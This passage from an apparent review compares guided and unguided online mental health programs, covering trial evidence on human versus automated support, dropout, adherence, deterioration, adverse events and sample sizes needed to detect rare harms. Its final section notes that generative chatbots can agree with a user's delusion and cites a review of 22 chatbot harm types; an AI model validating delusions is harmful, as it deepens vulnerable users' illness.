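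There is better evidence that a non-clinician guide is more useful than no guide. In six trials, adding one improved outcomes by 0.17 (0.11 to 0.23) over the same program alone, and the interval stays above zero under the conventional calculation too. However, three-quarters of the participants were in a single trial on quitting smoking, where 14% of people with a guide and 11% of people without one had abstained for 30 days. The other five trials each had only 30 to 83 people across the two groups.

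Most of the non-clinicians set goals with participants and monitored their progress. One trial used peers who talked about their own recovery. Leung and colleagues note that trial reports often describe the guides' roles and qualifications poorly, which makes it hard to tell which tasks a layperson can take on. The results give a clinic reasonable grounds for training non-clinicians to encourage people through a course, but not for asking them to judge suicide risk, which is a different skill.

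### What software can replace

Software can remind a user about a lesson or praise a finished one as easily as a person can, but users may not respond in the same way. According to the theory of supportive accountability, people do more of the work when they expect to account for it to someone they trust and consider competent. *Implementing Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety in Adults*, a systematic review, links lenient support, for example over unfinished homework, with poorer outcomes. That fits the theory, but the link could also arise because supporters are more lenient with people who are already struggling.

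On average, human guidance has only a small advantage over technological guidance. In *Man vs. machine*, it reduced symptoms by 0.11 standard deviations more, or about 0.6 points on the PHQ-9. The advantage in adherence was larger, between 0.26 and 0.29, so people did noticeably more of the course when a human guided them.

Koelen later led a trial that shows the same gap between use and benefit. In *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students*, Koelen, Klein and colleagues (2024) randomised 801 students at the University of Amsterdam who had raised anxiety or depression. One group took an online course of seven sessions and a later booster, with detailed written feedback from psychologists. Another took the same course with automatic messages of encouragement, and the rest received usual care. Both versions included reminders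 for students who stopped logging in. The researchers did not tell students which version they had, although many must have worked it out from the personal feedback.

PHQ-9 scores fell by 3.0 points in both the psychologist-guided and computer-guided groups, and by 2.5 points with usual care. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the two guided groups either. The psychologists kept more students going, with 27% of their group completing at least seven of the eight sessions, compared with 16% of the computer-guided group. Feedback took about 30 minutes per session and the average student in the psychologist-guided group did 3.3 sessions, so each student needed about 100 minutes of a psychologist's time, or roughly 15 hours for every additional student who completed the course.

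This is weaker evidence against human guidance than it appears. Neither version of the course was significantly better than usual care after treatment, and a guide can add little to a course that has little effect. Almost half of the research data were missing, so the results depend heavily on statistical estimates of the missing scores. The psychologists also wrote feedback only after a student had finished a session, so the 24% of their group who never finished one got none, and the others waited nearly four days for it on average. A guide who telephoned students before they gave up might have achieved more.

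In the trial by Bur and colleagues, a human guide helped but automated emails did not. Software that responds to what the user is doing may work better. The best evidence for this comes from an Israeli program for parents of young children with behaviour problems. Its designers added features that push parents to practise, an approach they call therapeutic persuasiveness. Parents get text messages with tips just before they collect their children from childcare. They also answer short daily questions about whether they used the new skill, receive automatic feedback, and see optional lessons chosen to suit their answers.

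In a small randomised trial, 69% of parents who used this version completed every module, compared with 28% of those who used a basic version. Their children's behaviour also improved more, with effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.54 on two measures. The 41-point gap in completion is larger than the 11 points that psychologists added among the Amsterdam students, although parents and students differ in many ways. *The Impact of Mechanisms of Action on Adherence and Outcomes* (Baumel and Aderka, 2025) describes another randomised trial of the same design features without a guide.

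Saar, Brandes and Baumel (2025), in *Does human support add value to persuasive design-based digital mental health interventions?*, then asked whether adding a human supporter could improve the persuasive version. They matched 38 parents who had used it alone in the earlier trial with 38 from a later study who also had a supporter, a licensed educational psychologist. The paired parents had similar incomes, children and starting problems. The supporter acknowledged progress, gave personal tips and wrote to parents who had gone quiet. Parents sent her about six messages each and spent an average of 8.6 minutes on the phone with her over the whole program.

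The supported parents logged in on more days, but they spent about the same total time on the program and were no more likely to finish it. Problem scores on the main scale of child behaviour, which runs from 36 to 252, fell by 38 points without the supporter and by 29 points with her, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parents rated their bond with the program almost identically, at 5.15 out of 7 without a supporter and 5.14 with one.

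Saar and colleagues conclude that good design may make human support unnecessary, but their study was too small to reliably detect a typical guide's effect. A study with 38 pairs has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and guides usually add less than half of that. The study did not randomly assign parents to a supporter, so the two groups could have differed in ways the matching missed. The analysis also left out parents who did not return the final questionnaire, which raised the unsupported program's completion rate to 82%, compared with 69% when the earlier trial counted everyone. Baumel both designed the program and co-wrote the study. The randomised comparison of the two software versions is more convincing than the matched comparison with a human supporter.

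People with few symptoms may gain little from human contact, and some seem to avoid it. Renfrew and colleagues randomised 605 members of a religious organisation to a ten-week wellbeing program with automated emails alone, emails plus personal texts from a coach, or emails plus weekly video meetings. Those who stayed to the end watched an average of 6.0, 6.5 and 6.8 of the ten video lessons respectively, differences that chance could explain. Their wellbeing improved by similar amounts. But 32% of the people assigned to video meetings withdrew before the program began, compared with 22% of those assigned to emails only. Making human contact compulsory could therefore drive away some of the people a service is meant to help.

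Some of the trials that favour software also relied on people in less visible ways. Every student in the Amsterdam trial had a diagnostic interview by telephone before randomisation, and staff in the Israeli studies telephoned every parent to confirm eligibility. The Amsterdam trial also used automatic alerts for students who reported low mood and thoughts of death. About 13% of students in the two course groups triggered at least one alert, and counsellors telephoned them to assess the risk of suicide. The computer-guided group had no human help with the lessons, but people still decided who was suitable and responded when someone seemed in danger. The case for letting software take over encouragement is therefore much stronger than the case for letting it screen participants or respond to risk.

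### How many minutes

Most guides spend little time on each person. In *Therapist-guided, Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for adolescents with body dysmorphic disorder*, therapists spent an average of 7.9 minutes per week on each family (range 3.5 to 22.3). The coach and clinician in the anxiety trial by Johnston and colleagues aimed for about ten minutes. In *Understanding Client Difficulties in Transdiagnostic Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behaviour Therapy*, the clinic expected therapists to spend 15 minutes on each email, or longer if a patient needed it. The depression program Selfapy took more time. In *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Depressive Disorders*, Krämer, Köhne-Volland and colleagues (2022) tested it with a weekly 25-minute telephone call.

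The available trials are not enough to work out how much benefit each extra minute of support brings. Longer support does not reliably go with better results. Selfapy's weekly calls had an advantage of 0.27 over the unguided version, while the Amsterdam psychologists spent a similar time on each session and made no measurable difference to symptoms. But the two trials used different courses, patients and kinds of contact, so the number of minutes may not have affected the results.

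The most useful trials give everyone the same course and randomise the amount of support. *Alcohol and drug use among clients receiving internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy* reports one such trial at a Canadian clinic. Some patients heard from their therapist once a week, while others also got a reply to each of their emails within one business day. The faster replies made no significant difference to completion or outcomes. This suggests that a clinic offering weekly support does not need to promise quick replies, but it does not show whether five minutes of support a week would work as well as fifteen.

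Clinic records cannot show how the amount of contact affects outcomes, because therapists give more time to people who are doing badly. The therapists who allowed 15 minutes per email also telephoned patients whose symptom scores had risen by five points or who had not logged in for a week. Their records could make extra support look harmful, even though the patients' worsening had caused it. Estimating a dose-response curve would require a trial that randomises people on the same course to several amounts of contact, such as 0, 5, 15 and 30 minutes a week. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between any two amounts, the trial would need about 400 people in each group.

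## Dropout and completion of treatment

Human guides have a clearer effect on how much of a course people complete than on how they feel afterwards. For example, regular guidance improved adherence more than guidance on request, but symptoms did not differ significantly. How much this matters depends on what people lose by stopping early, which is hard to work out, partly because "dropout" has two meanings in trial reports.

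A study dropout is a participant who did not complete the trial's final assessment. Adherence is the share of the planned treatment that a participant completed. Suppose Anna and Ben start the same six-lesson course. Anna finishes every lesson but doesn't answer the final questionnaire, so she is a study dropout with 100% adherence. Ben stops after one lesson but answers the questionnaire, so he has 17% adherence but is not a study dropout. *Using Cluster Analysis to Explore Engagement and e-Attainment as Emergent Behavior* traces the distinction to Eysenbach, who in 2005 called the two kinds of loss "dropout attrition" and "nonusage attrition".

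People with low adherence may still have benefited from treatment. Someone may stop after the fourth of six lessons because their mood has lifted and they have learned what they needed. In *Dropout From an Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Intervention*, Lawler, Earley and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 participants about their experience of an online course and pointed to emerging evidence that people can benefit without completing a set number of modules. High adherence can also be misleading, since a person can click through all six lessons without trying any of the exercises.

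The choice of measure also changes how successful a program looks. *Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression* (Forbes, Keleher and colleagues, 2023), a review funded by the drug company Otsuka, covered 94 studies. In those studies, 44% of participants completed every module, but the average participant received 61% of the available treatment.

### How guidance affects dropout and adherence

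Karyotaki and colleagues reported both measures for their trials of online CBT for depression. Adherence figures come from the 25 studies that recorded it.

| Group | Missed the final assessment | Average share of sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Guided | 25% | 76% |
| Self-guided | 29% | 54% |
| Usual care | 22% | Not applicable |
| Waiting list | 19% | Not applicable |

The courses had eight sessions on average, so guided patients completed about six and self-guided patients about four. Yet study dropout differed by only four percentage points, which understates how much guides affect whether people persist with treatment.

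People on the waiting list were the least likely to drop out, although they had no treatment to follow. They may have answered the last questionnaire because they were about to start the course, while people who had fallen behind on the lessons may have been embarrassed to reply. Study dropout therefore partly measures people's relationship with the research team.

Dropout still matters because researchers have to estimate the missing scores. Suppose dropouts in both groups were two PHQ-9 points worse than estimated. The guided average would be 0.50 points too low and the self-guided average 0.58 points too low, so the true benefit of guidance would be about 0.9 points instead of 0.8. A gap of four percentage points in dropout therefore has little effect on the estimated benefit if the missing people are alike in both groups. The error could be larger if self-guided patients mostly left because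 they were disappointed and guided patients mostly left because they had recovered.

The 22-point gap in adherence probably overstates the effect of a guide, since most of the guided and self-guided groups came from different trials. *Impact of guidance on intervention adherence in computerised interventions for mental health* (Musiat, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies, many of which compared the same program with and without a guide. Guidance raised the average amount completed by 0.29 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.40), and full completion was 12 percentage points higher. At that rate, a service would have to guide about eight people for one more to finish. The 12-point gain is close to the 11 points that psychologists added among the Amsterdam students.

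### The odd result for full coaching

The 141-trial network meta-analysis for depression measured only study dropout. Compared with usual care, the risk of missing the final assessment was 1.13 times as high with minimal coaching (0.88 to 1.46), 1.20 times as high with therapeutic support (0.98 to 1.48) and 1.61 times as high with technical support (1.21 to 2.15). If 22% of people in usual care dropped out, about 25% would drop out with minimal coaching, 26% with therapeutic support and 35% with technical support.

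More people dropped out with full coaching than with minimal coaching, with a ratio of 1.32 (1.02 to 1.72). This is surprising, because full coaches do everything minimal coaches do and also comment on the homework. Assuming the same 22% baseline, about 33% of people would drop out with full coaching, eight percentage points more than with a coach who only encourages them.

The difference may well be due to chance, because the interval barely excludes 1 and this is again one of 21 comparisons. The order also changed at the later assessments, between three and twelve months after randomisation, when courses with no support had the lowest dropout (1.02 times usual care, 0.84 to 1.23) and support on demand had the highest (1.58, 1.11 to 2.26). If the kind of support determined who stayed in a study, the order should be more stable. Minimal coaches, some of whom telephoned every week, may also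 have been better at getting people to return a questionnaire. These results don't show that people with a full coach did fewer lessons.

In *Dismantling, optimising and personalising internet cognitive-behavioural therapy for depression*, Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues examined treatment dropout directly. For trials with individual records, they counted a person as having dropped out of treatment if they completed less than 80% of the program. They broke each program into components, such as relaxation exercises, automated reminders and human encouragement, and estimated the effect of each. The method assumes that a component has the same effect whichever other components it is combined with.

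Human and automated encouragement together cut the odds of treatment dropout by about two-thirds (odds ratio 0.32, interval 0.13 to 0.93). If half of users would normally drop out, about a quarter would do so with both, though the interval runs from 12% to 48%. Only 15 trials contributed data, and the separate estimates for human and automated encouragement were too imprecise to show which reduced dropout more. The encouragement contained no therapeutic advice, so Furukawa and colleagues suggest that trained laypeople could provide it.

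### Why people might persist for a person

*Supportive Accountability* (Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman, 2011) proposes that people persist when they have to answer to someone they trust. For example, Ben and his coach might agree on Monday that Ben will write down two anxious thoughts by Friday, and the coach might explain why the exercise is useful. Ben knows the coach will ask about it and expects helpful feedback, not a reprimand.

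Accountability can backfire. Mohr and colleagues drew on organisational psychology, where holding people to account for a process usually makes them do more of it, while holding them to account for a result tends to lower adherence and cause distress. The coach should therefore ask whether Ben did the exercise, not why his depression score is still high. Ben should know in advance that the coach will ask, because people who face an unexpected demand tend to defend what they did instead of reflecting on it. He may also do less if he feels the coach is monitoring him to control him. People who are already strongly motivated should need less support.

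This could explain the result for full coaching, if some users felt judged by comments on their homework. But that is a guess made after seeing the data, and the theory itself needs testing. Mohr and colleagues found little useful clinical research to build on and presented each part of their model as a hypothesis.

Later studies have tested the supportive accountability model unevenly. *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions* (Kwok, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 studies of programs with human support and found that few explicitly addressed the bond with the supporter or whether users considered the supporter legitimate. In *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?*, people with a telephone coach did not feel significantly more accountable than people without one. Many participants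 were lost to follow-up, so the trial could have missed a difference. But the uncoached participants already felt moderately accountable, perhaps because the website gave them friendly weekly feedback or because they knew they were in a study.

If that is right, software can create some accountability without a guide. The Israeli parenting program is consistent with this, since its persuasive version raised completion by 41 percentage points with no human supporter. However, Mohr and colleagues judged that ordinary automated reminder emails improve adherence significantly less than human support does, which agrees with later comparisons of human and technological guidance. The human may not have to be a clinician. According to *Enhancing Engagement, Practice Integration, and Skill Learning in Mobile Technology–Delivered Interventions*, peers who act as coaches improve engagement as much as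 licensed clinicians do.

### Does doing more of the course explain feeling better?

If guides help mainly by getting people to do more lessons, anything that raises completion should improve symptoms. Bur, Bielinski and colleagues (2022), in *Working alliance and adherence mediate the effect of guidance*, tested whether guides help in this way, using data from 302 participants in the Swiss factorial trial. Guides wrote to each participant every week with feedback and praise, which took 107 minutes per person over the eight weeks. The researchers combined clicks, topics, exercises and time spent into one measure of adherence, then calculated how much of the guides' effect on depression it could explain.

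Adherence accounted for 29% of the effect. Adding the working alliance, meaning participants' bond with the team and their agreement with the program's tasks and goals, raised this to 38%. The remaining 62% of this small effect was unexplained. Guided participants might have felt better because someone took an interest in them, or they might have rated the same symptoms as milder. They were also more likely to complete the final questionnaire (74% versus 64%), so differences in who answered could have affected the comparison.

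Even the 29% may not be causal, because the trial randomised guidance but participants decided how much of the program to do. Someone whose mood improves in week three may find it easier to log in during week four, so the improvement would cause the adherence. The interval for the part of the effect that ran through adherence also barely excluded zero.

Bur and colleagues conclude that agreement on tasks and goals matters more than the bond with the people providing treatment, but their evidence is mixed. After two weeks and only two emails, guided participants rated the bond 0.71 standard deviations higher than unguided participants did. The estimated effect through the bond was then slightly larger than the effect through agreement on goals, but the estimate was less precise and so not statistically significant. By the end of treatment, the estimate for the bond was much smaller.

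Research on apps also suggests a weak link between use and improvement. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 trials for depression and anxiety and found a correlation of 0.16 (0.09 to 0.21). Differences in use could therefore account for less than 3% of the variation in improvement. Seven more trials reported no significant association but gave no figures. Counting their correlations as zero lowered the pooled correlation to 0.11.

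These figures allow a rough check on the Swiss result. If the whole correlation of 0.16 were causal, and guidance raised completion by 0.29 standard deviations, the additional work would improve symptoms by:

0.29 × 0.16 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

That is about a third of the 0.15 that a guide seems to add for depression, and close to the 29% in the Swiss trial. The true share could be lower, because some people use an app more when it is already helping them, or higher, because logins are a crude measure of therapeutic work. Researchers would have to randomise people to different amounts of treatment to find out.

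Encouragement sharply reduced treatment dropout in Furukawa and colleagues' analysis, but whether it made people feel better is uncertain. It lowered PHQ-9 scores by an estimated 0.55 points, with an interval from a 1.75-point reduction to a 0.65-point increase. A service should therefore be careful about treating completion as a substitute for recovery.

### Use outside trials

Most people who download a mental health app soon stop using it. Forbes and colleagues cite a study of 93 Android apps in which 3.9% of users were active on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. *Real-World Meditation App Engagement* reports newer data on the meditation app Medito, where use was higher but also fell over time. Of 655 participants, 28% used the app on day 7, 19% on day 14 and 16% on day 30. Most had intended to meditate for ten minutes a day, or 300 minutes over the month, but 79% did less than 100 minutes and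 about half did roughly one session or less.

These percentages are not directly comparable with adherence in trials, because a person who meditates on days 29 and 31 counts as absent on day 30, and many people download a free app out of curiosity without planning to finish it. Completion rates are a fairer comparison. *Using Cluster Analysis* cites a review of eleven programs in ordinary use, in which between 0.5% and 28.6% of users completed everything. In the trials and pilot studies that Forbes and colleagues reviewed, 44% did.

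There is less evidence on generative chatbots. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* reports that users often returned for another session, but its users were self-selected and the study did not use a validated measure of improvement. An open-ended chatbot also has no final lesson, so it is unclear what would count as completing treatment.

Trials retain participants partly because of whom they recruit. Sanatkar, Baldwin and colleagues (2021), in *e-Mental Health Program Usage Patterns in Randomized Controlled Trials*, point out that volunteers may be more motivated to follow instructions than other users. This is a particular concern for programs the public can use with little or no supervision. Trial participants have also read an information sheet, given consent and often talked to a researcher, and they know that someone will ask for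 their scores at the end. So even a "self-guided" group in a trial has some of the accountability that Mohr and colleagues describe.

A developer's own data can make an app look more effective than it is by including only the people who stayed. In *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App*, users who repeated the questionnaires had improved on depression, anxiety, life satisfaction and wellbeing. But only 787 of 3,237 users repeated them, and the before-and-after comparison covers 522 people, or 16% of the total. Those who felt no better may have deleted the app. There was also no control group, so some of the improvement could have happened without the app.

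The average benefit of a self-guided course is therefore probably smaller in ordinary use than in trials. In Karyotaki and colleagues' data, self-guided patients completed 54% of the course and scored 0.9 PHQ-9 points lower than patients in usual care. If the benefit were proportional to the amount completed, a service whose users completed 15% would lower scores by about a quarter of a point. The weak correlation between use and improvement suggests the benefit would shrink less than this. However, that correlation comes from people who joined trials, so it is a poor guide to outcomes for people who leave after a few minutes.

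It is harder to predict whether a guide would help more or less outside trials. A guide could help more there, because more people are at risk of stopping and no research team reminds them. Trials that compare guided and self-guided versions cannot measure this, because both groups have contact with the researchers. But a guide can only help people who accept the contact, and compulsory video meetings seem to have put off some of Renfrew and colleagues' participants.

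## Worsening and other adverse events

People may stop a course early because they have recovered, lost interest or become more ill. A completion rate does not distinguish between these reasons, so trials need to record worsening and other adverse events separately. Researchers use several terms for these events, and the same trial can look safe or worrying depending on which term they choose.

### One case under four definitions

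Suppose Clara starts an online course for depression with a PHQ-9 score of 16. She reports on the ninth question that she had thoughts of death or self-harm on several days in the past two weeks. By week four, her sleep and concentration have improved and her total score has fallen to 13, but she now has those thoughts nearly every day.

| Term | Meaning | Does it fit Clara in week four? |
|---|---|---|
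| Deterioration | A worsening of symptoms larger than measurement error would explain | No, because her total score fell |
| Adverse event | Any harmful occurrence during treatment, whatever its cause | Yes, because her suicidal thoughts became more frequent |
| Serious adverse event | An adverse event that leads to death, disability or a hospital stay, would have done so without preventive action, or is otherwise medically important | Only if she comes to that kind of danger |
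| Harm caused by the treatment | A worse outcome than she would have had without the treatment | Nobody can tell from her case alone |

Deterioration is the easiest of the four to calculate. Researchers usually divide the change in a person's score by the change that measurement error would typically produce:

reliable change index = (later score − earlier score) ÷ (SD × √(2 × (1 − r)))

SD is the standard deviation of scores before treatment, and r is the scale's test-retest reliability, which is close to 1 if people whose condition is stable get similar scores each time. When higher scores are worse, an index above 1.96 counts as deterioration. With a standard deviation of 5.4 and a reliability of 0.84, this requires a rise of about six points on the PHQ-9, so Clara would have to reach 22 to count as having deteriorated. Someone who starts at 22 can't rise that much, because the scale stops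 at 27. Deterioration rates therefore leave out worsening in some of the most depressed patients.

Harm caused by the treatment is the hardest to establish. An exercise about past failures might have set off Clara's suicidal thoughts, or they might have grown just as frequent without the course. The course could also have worsened these thoughts while improving her sleep. Only a comparison between similar groups can show whether a treatment makes such events more common. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* reports that 48 app users, 22.7% of those who answered, had suicidal thoughts at follow-up, compared with 24.4% in the control group. This is only mildly reassuring, since 60% of the app group and 41% of the control group did not provide data.

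On average, online treatment seems to reduce suicidal thoughts. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy to Reduce Suicidal Ideation* pooled six trials of programs aimed at such thoughts and found a reduction of 0.29 standard deviations compared with controls (0.19 to 0.40). The evidence for ordinary depression courses like Clara's is weaker. In the trial analysed in *Suicidal ideation following internet-delivered tailored CBT for depression* (Käll and Andersson, 2024), 38% of participants reported suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 before treatment, as did 13% of those who answered it afterwards. There was no untreated group, so some of that fall could be natural recovery.

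Participants with weekly support and those with support on request did not differ significantly, but the interval was wide enough to include a large advantage for either group. The trial also excluded seven people with suicidal plans or preparations, so it offers a clinic little guidance on what to do if Clara's suicidal thoughts turn into plans.

Experts disagree with the drug-trial definition of a serious adverse event, which also covers birth defects. In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024) surveyed 20 specialists in digital mental health over three rounds. In the last round, 94% agreed that a suicide attempt is serious even if it does not lead to a hospital stay, and all agreed that an increase in self-harm is serious. But 89% said that short-term distress from facing painful experiences is part of therapy and should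 not count as an adverse event, though 83% wanted services to monitor it. Clara's case shows why such monitoring is difficult, because in week four a passing reaction and the start of a crisis can produce the same answer on a questionnaire.

### Deterioration with and without a guide

Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, analysed the records of 3,805 people with depressive symptoms from 13 trials of self-guided courses. Ebert, Donkin and colleagues (2016), in *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?*, analysed the records of 2,079 people from 18 trials of guided treatment. Both teams counted the people who deteriorated between the start and end of treatment, and compared the treated groups with control groups.

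| Treatment | Deteriorated with treatment | Deteriorated in control group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-guided | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Guided | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Guided, people with low education | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| Guided, people with more education | 3.7% | 8.1% |

Both kinds of treatment lowered the risk of deterioration overall. The odds were 38% lower with a self-guided course than without one (17% to 54%), or about one fewer case for every 30 people treated. When Karyotaki and colleagues counted any rise of a point or more in symptom scores, 26% of the self-guided group and 35% of the control group had got worse. Most of those rises were too small to distinguish from measurement error.

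Missing scores make the self-guided result less certain. About 28% of the course group and 22% of the control group did not complete the final questionnaire, and the researchers estimated their scores from those of similar people who did. If people left because they were getting worse, the estimates would be too optimistic. Among those in the course group who answered, 6.1% deteriorated. If the rate among the group's dropouts was about 17%, and the control group's dropouts did no worse than other controls, the course's advantage would disappear. Such a large difference between dropouts and those who answered is possible. Missing scores can have a large effect in a small trial. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes one in which the deterioration rate rises from 3% to 12.1% if everyone with missing data is counted as worse.

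The finding on education is notable but uncertain. Among people who had not completed high school, the risk of deterioration was 1.72 times as high with guided treatment as without it, but the interval runs from 0.53 to 5.61. The difference between the two education groups was statistically significant, but Ebert and colleagues tested twelve characteristics of patients, treatments and trials, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

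Ebert and colleagues suggest that people who struggle with the reading may lose confidence and become more hopeless. If so, the problem should be at least as large in self-guided courses, where nobody explains difficult passages. Karyotaki and colleagues did not find that people with low education worsened more often, but their data included only about 260 such people, too few to rule it out. People with low education also responded to guided treatment about as often as others did, with roughly one extra responder for every three people treated. It therefore makes sense to monitor them more closely, as Ebert and colleagues recommend, but not to refuse them treatment.

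### Why the two analyses do not show that guidance prevents harm

We can't conclude from deterioration rates of 3.4% with a guide and 5.8% without one that a guide prevents about two cases per 100 patients. The trials must have differed in something besides guidance, because the control groups, which had no guided course in either analysis, also had a lower deterioration rate in the guided trials (7.6%, compared with 9.1%). For example, about half of the guided comparisons required a confirmed diagnosis of major depression, and most of the guided trials used a waiting list or another inactive control. Several of the self-guided trials used usual care or a placebo program, which could have helped some people in the control group.

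Compared with their respective controls, guided treatment reduced the risk of deterioration by 53% and self-guided treatment by about 36%. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a risk ratio of 0.73 for guided versus self-guided treatment, with a range from 0.42 to 1.27. Guidance might therefore prevent anywhere from none to more than half of the cases that occur without it. This estimate is indirect, like many of those for symptom relief.

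It is less clear whether treatment protects other groups from deteriorating. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) reports that 6.7% of app users deteriorated across 13 groups. Their odds of deteriorating were 21% lower than in control groups, with an interval from 38% lower to 1% higher. For depression during pregnancy and after birth, Ciharova and colleagues estimated that treatment reduced the odds by 20%, with an interval from a 51% reduction to a 32% increase.

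A low deterioration rate in ordinary care can also depend on what staff do when someone gets worse. *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service* reports a deterioration rate of 3.8% across all its guidance formats. The service refers people whose symptoms worsen to more intensive care, so even users with the least guidance have access to human help.

### A trial that randomised the therapist

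Maroti, Ljungdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotional awareness and expression therapy (I-EAET)*, compared guided and unguided versions of a treatment that can be upsetting. They recruited Swedish adults with long-lasting physical symptoms, such as pain and fatigue, that doctors could not fully explain. The therapy is based on the idea that unresolved trauma and conflict can keep such symptoms going. Participants learn to notice feelings they usually avoid, write about painful events, and practise expressing emotions in close relationships.

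The researchers randomised 154 people to ten online modules over ten weeks, with or without a therapist. The therapists wrote to each guided participant every week, sending an average of 16 messages of about 244 words each. Nine of the 15 therapists were psychology students in the later stages of training. Unguided participants had only technical support, but could contact a research coordinator in a crisis or if their symptoms became much worse.

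The main outcome was a 30-point scale of physical symptoms. Scores fell by an estimated 2.0 points with a therapist and 1.0 without one. The difference of 0.96 points was not significant (−0.37 to 2.29). This is an effect size of 0.21, close to what guides add in other treatments, but the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect below about 0.46. Ten weeks later, the guided group was 0.4 points better.

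Other measures also tended to favour guidance. Symptoms fell by at least half in 17% of guided participants (nine people) and 7% of unguided participants (four people). More guided participants also improved by three points or more (47% compared with 30%). Maroti and colleagues report that difference as significant, but they used a one-sided test, and it would not be significant in a conventional two-sided test. After treatment, guided participants scored 6.2 points lower (0.7 to 11.7) on an 80-point scale of post-traumatic stress symptoms, but the difference had almost vanished at follow-up. Differences in depression and anxiety were small throughout.

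Guided participants submitted homework for 7.5 modules on average and unguided participants for 6.8, a difference that chance could explain. Guided participants had to submit each week's homework before they could continue, while unguided participants could open a new module every week whether or not they had submitted homework.

Physical symptoms increased by at least half in 13 people, eight in the unguided group (10.3%) and five in the therapist-guided group (6.6%). The risk with a therapist was therefore 0.64 times the risk without one, with an interval of about 0.2 to 1.9. If these were the true rates, a trial would need about 900 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

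The total of 13 could also be too low, because only 109 of the 154 participants completed the physical symptom scale after treatment. Maroti and colleagues divided 13 by all 154 to get a rate of 8.4%, but the rate is 12% among those who completed the scale. The same number of participants got worse by 50% as improved by 50%, although a 50% rise is easier to reach from a low score. A person who starts at 6 needs only three more points.

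At follow-up, participants reported 784 negative effects on a checklist, about seven per person assessed. They blamed the treatment for 591 of these and gave 23 of those the highest severity rating. The guided and unguided groups blamed the treatment for similar proportions. Some of these effects, such as sadness or unpleasant memories, may be a normal part of facing avoided feelings. The results do not include the number of people who told a therapist or the coordinator about suicidal thoughts, although the researchers had defined an increase in suicidality as an adverse event. Even the unguided participants had some human attention, since everyone had two video interviews before this trial and the team monitored adverse events throughout.

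### How little trials record

Most trials report even less about harm. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 37 studies of self-help programs for young people, published between 2019 and 2024. Twelve explained how they assessed adverse events, eight reported what they found, and only four did both. Another three implied that no harm had occurred without describing how they had checked. Reporting is no better for adults. Only 55 of 171 app trials in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* reported adverse events.

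Researchers' methods also determine which adverse events they can find. Ten of the studies that Munir and colleagues reviewed used symptom or wellbeing scales, and five asked about risk or suicidal thoughts. Two relied on distressed participants to contact the team. In one study, a participant felt worse after an app asked for the names of three supportive people and they could not think of three. A symptom scale would probably miss an event like this. A coach might have noticed the blank answer and responded kindly, but an unguided app could do so only if its designer had foreseen the problem.

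A complete list of adverse events can include many that are unrelated to treatment. In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial with university students, the most common adverse events were fevers and colds. Researchers record all events because they cannot always know in advance which ones will be related to treatment. They then need to judge what caused each event and compare how often it occurred in each group.

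In Taher and colleagues' panel, 89% agreed that safety assessments should distinguish self-guided from clinician-guided treatment. One reason to do so is that guides also detect adverse events. Suppose that 20 people become suicidal in each of two groups of 1,000 users. A therapist who writes to users every week might learn of 15 cases, while the staff of a self-guided program might learn of four. The raw counts would make guided treatment look almost four times as dangerous, even though the same number of people became suicidal in each group. To compare the two fairly, researchers should ask everyone the same questions on the same schedule and have the answers judged by people who don't know which treatment each person received.

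Reporting is also weak once a product is on sale. In the UK, patients and professionals can use the Yellow Card scheme to report suspected side effects of medicines and medical devices, including digital treatments that count as devices. All the experts agreed that users do not know enough about this, and 83% said they had not known it themselves.

### What small trials cannot rule out

Suicide attempts and psychotic episodes are so rare in most trials that even perfect records would leave a lot of doubt. If the true rate of an event is p, the chance of seeing none among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce no events 5% of the time is approximately:

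p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of the 150 people in a trial attempts suicide, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. Among a million users, that would be 20,000 people. A trial with 3,000 people and no attempts would lower this limit to 0.1%, or 1,000 per million users.

Showing that one version is safer than another takes many more people. Suppose 0.1% of people with a guide and 0.2% of people without one have a serious event. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is:

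7.85 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

Trials have given useful information about common worsening, but they cannot show whether removing the guide doubles the risk of a rare catastrophe. A trial designed to detect that would need about 47,000 people, and more to make up for dropout. All 141 trials in the network meta-analysis for depression had a combined total of 32,197 participants. A health service should therefore take very little reassurance from a trial of 100 people that reports "no serious adverse events".

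### Harms specific to generative chatbots

A fixed lesson can upset someone, but unlike a generative chatbot, it can't agree with their delusion. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) collected 119 articles on chatbots' mental health harms for *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and identified 22 types of risk, from invented medical information to loss of privacy. Three of these risks seem especially important for deciding how much human involvement a chatbot needs.

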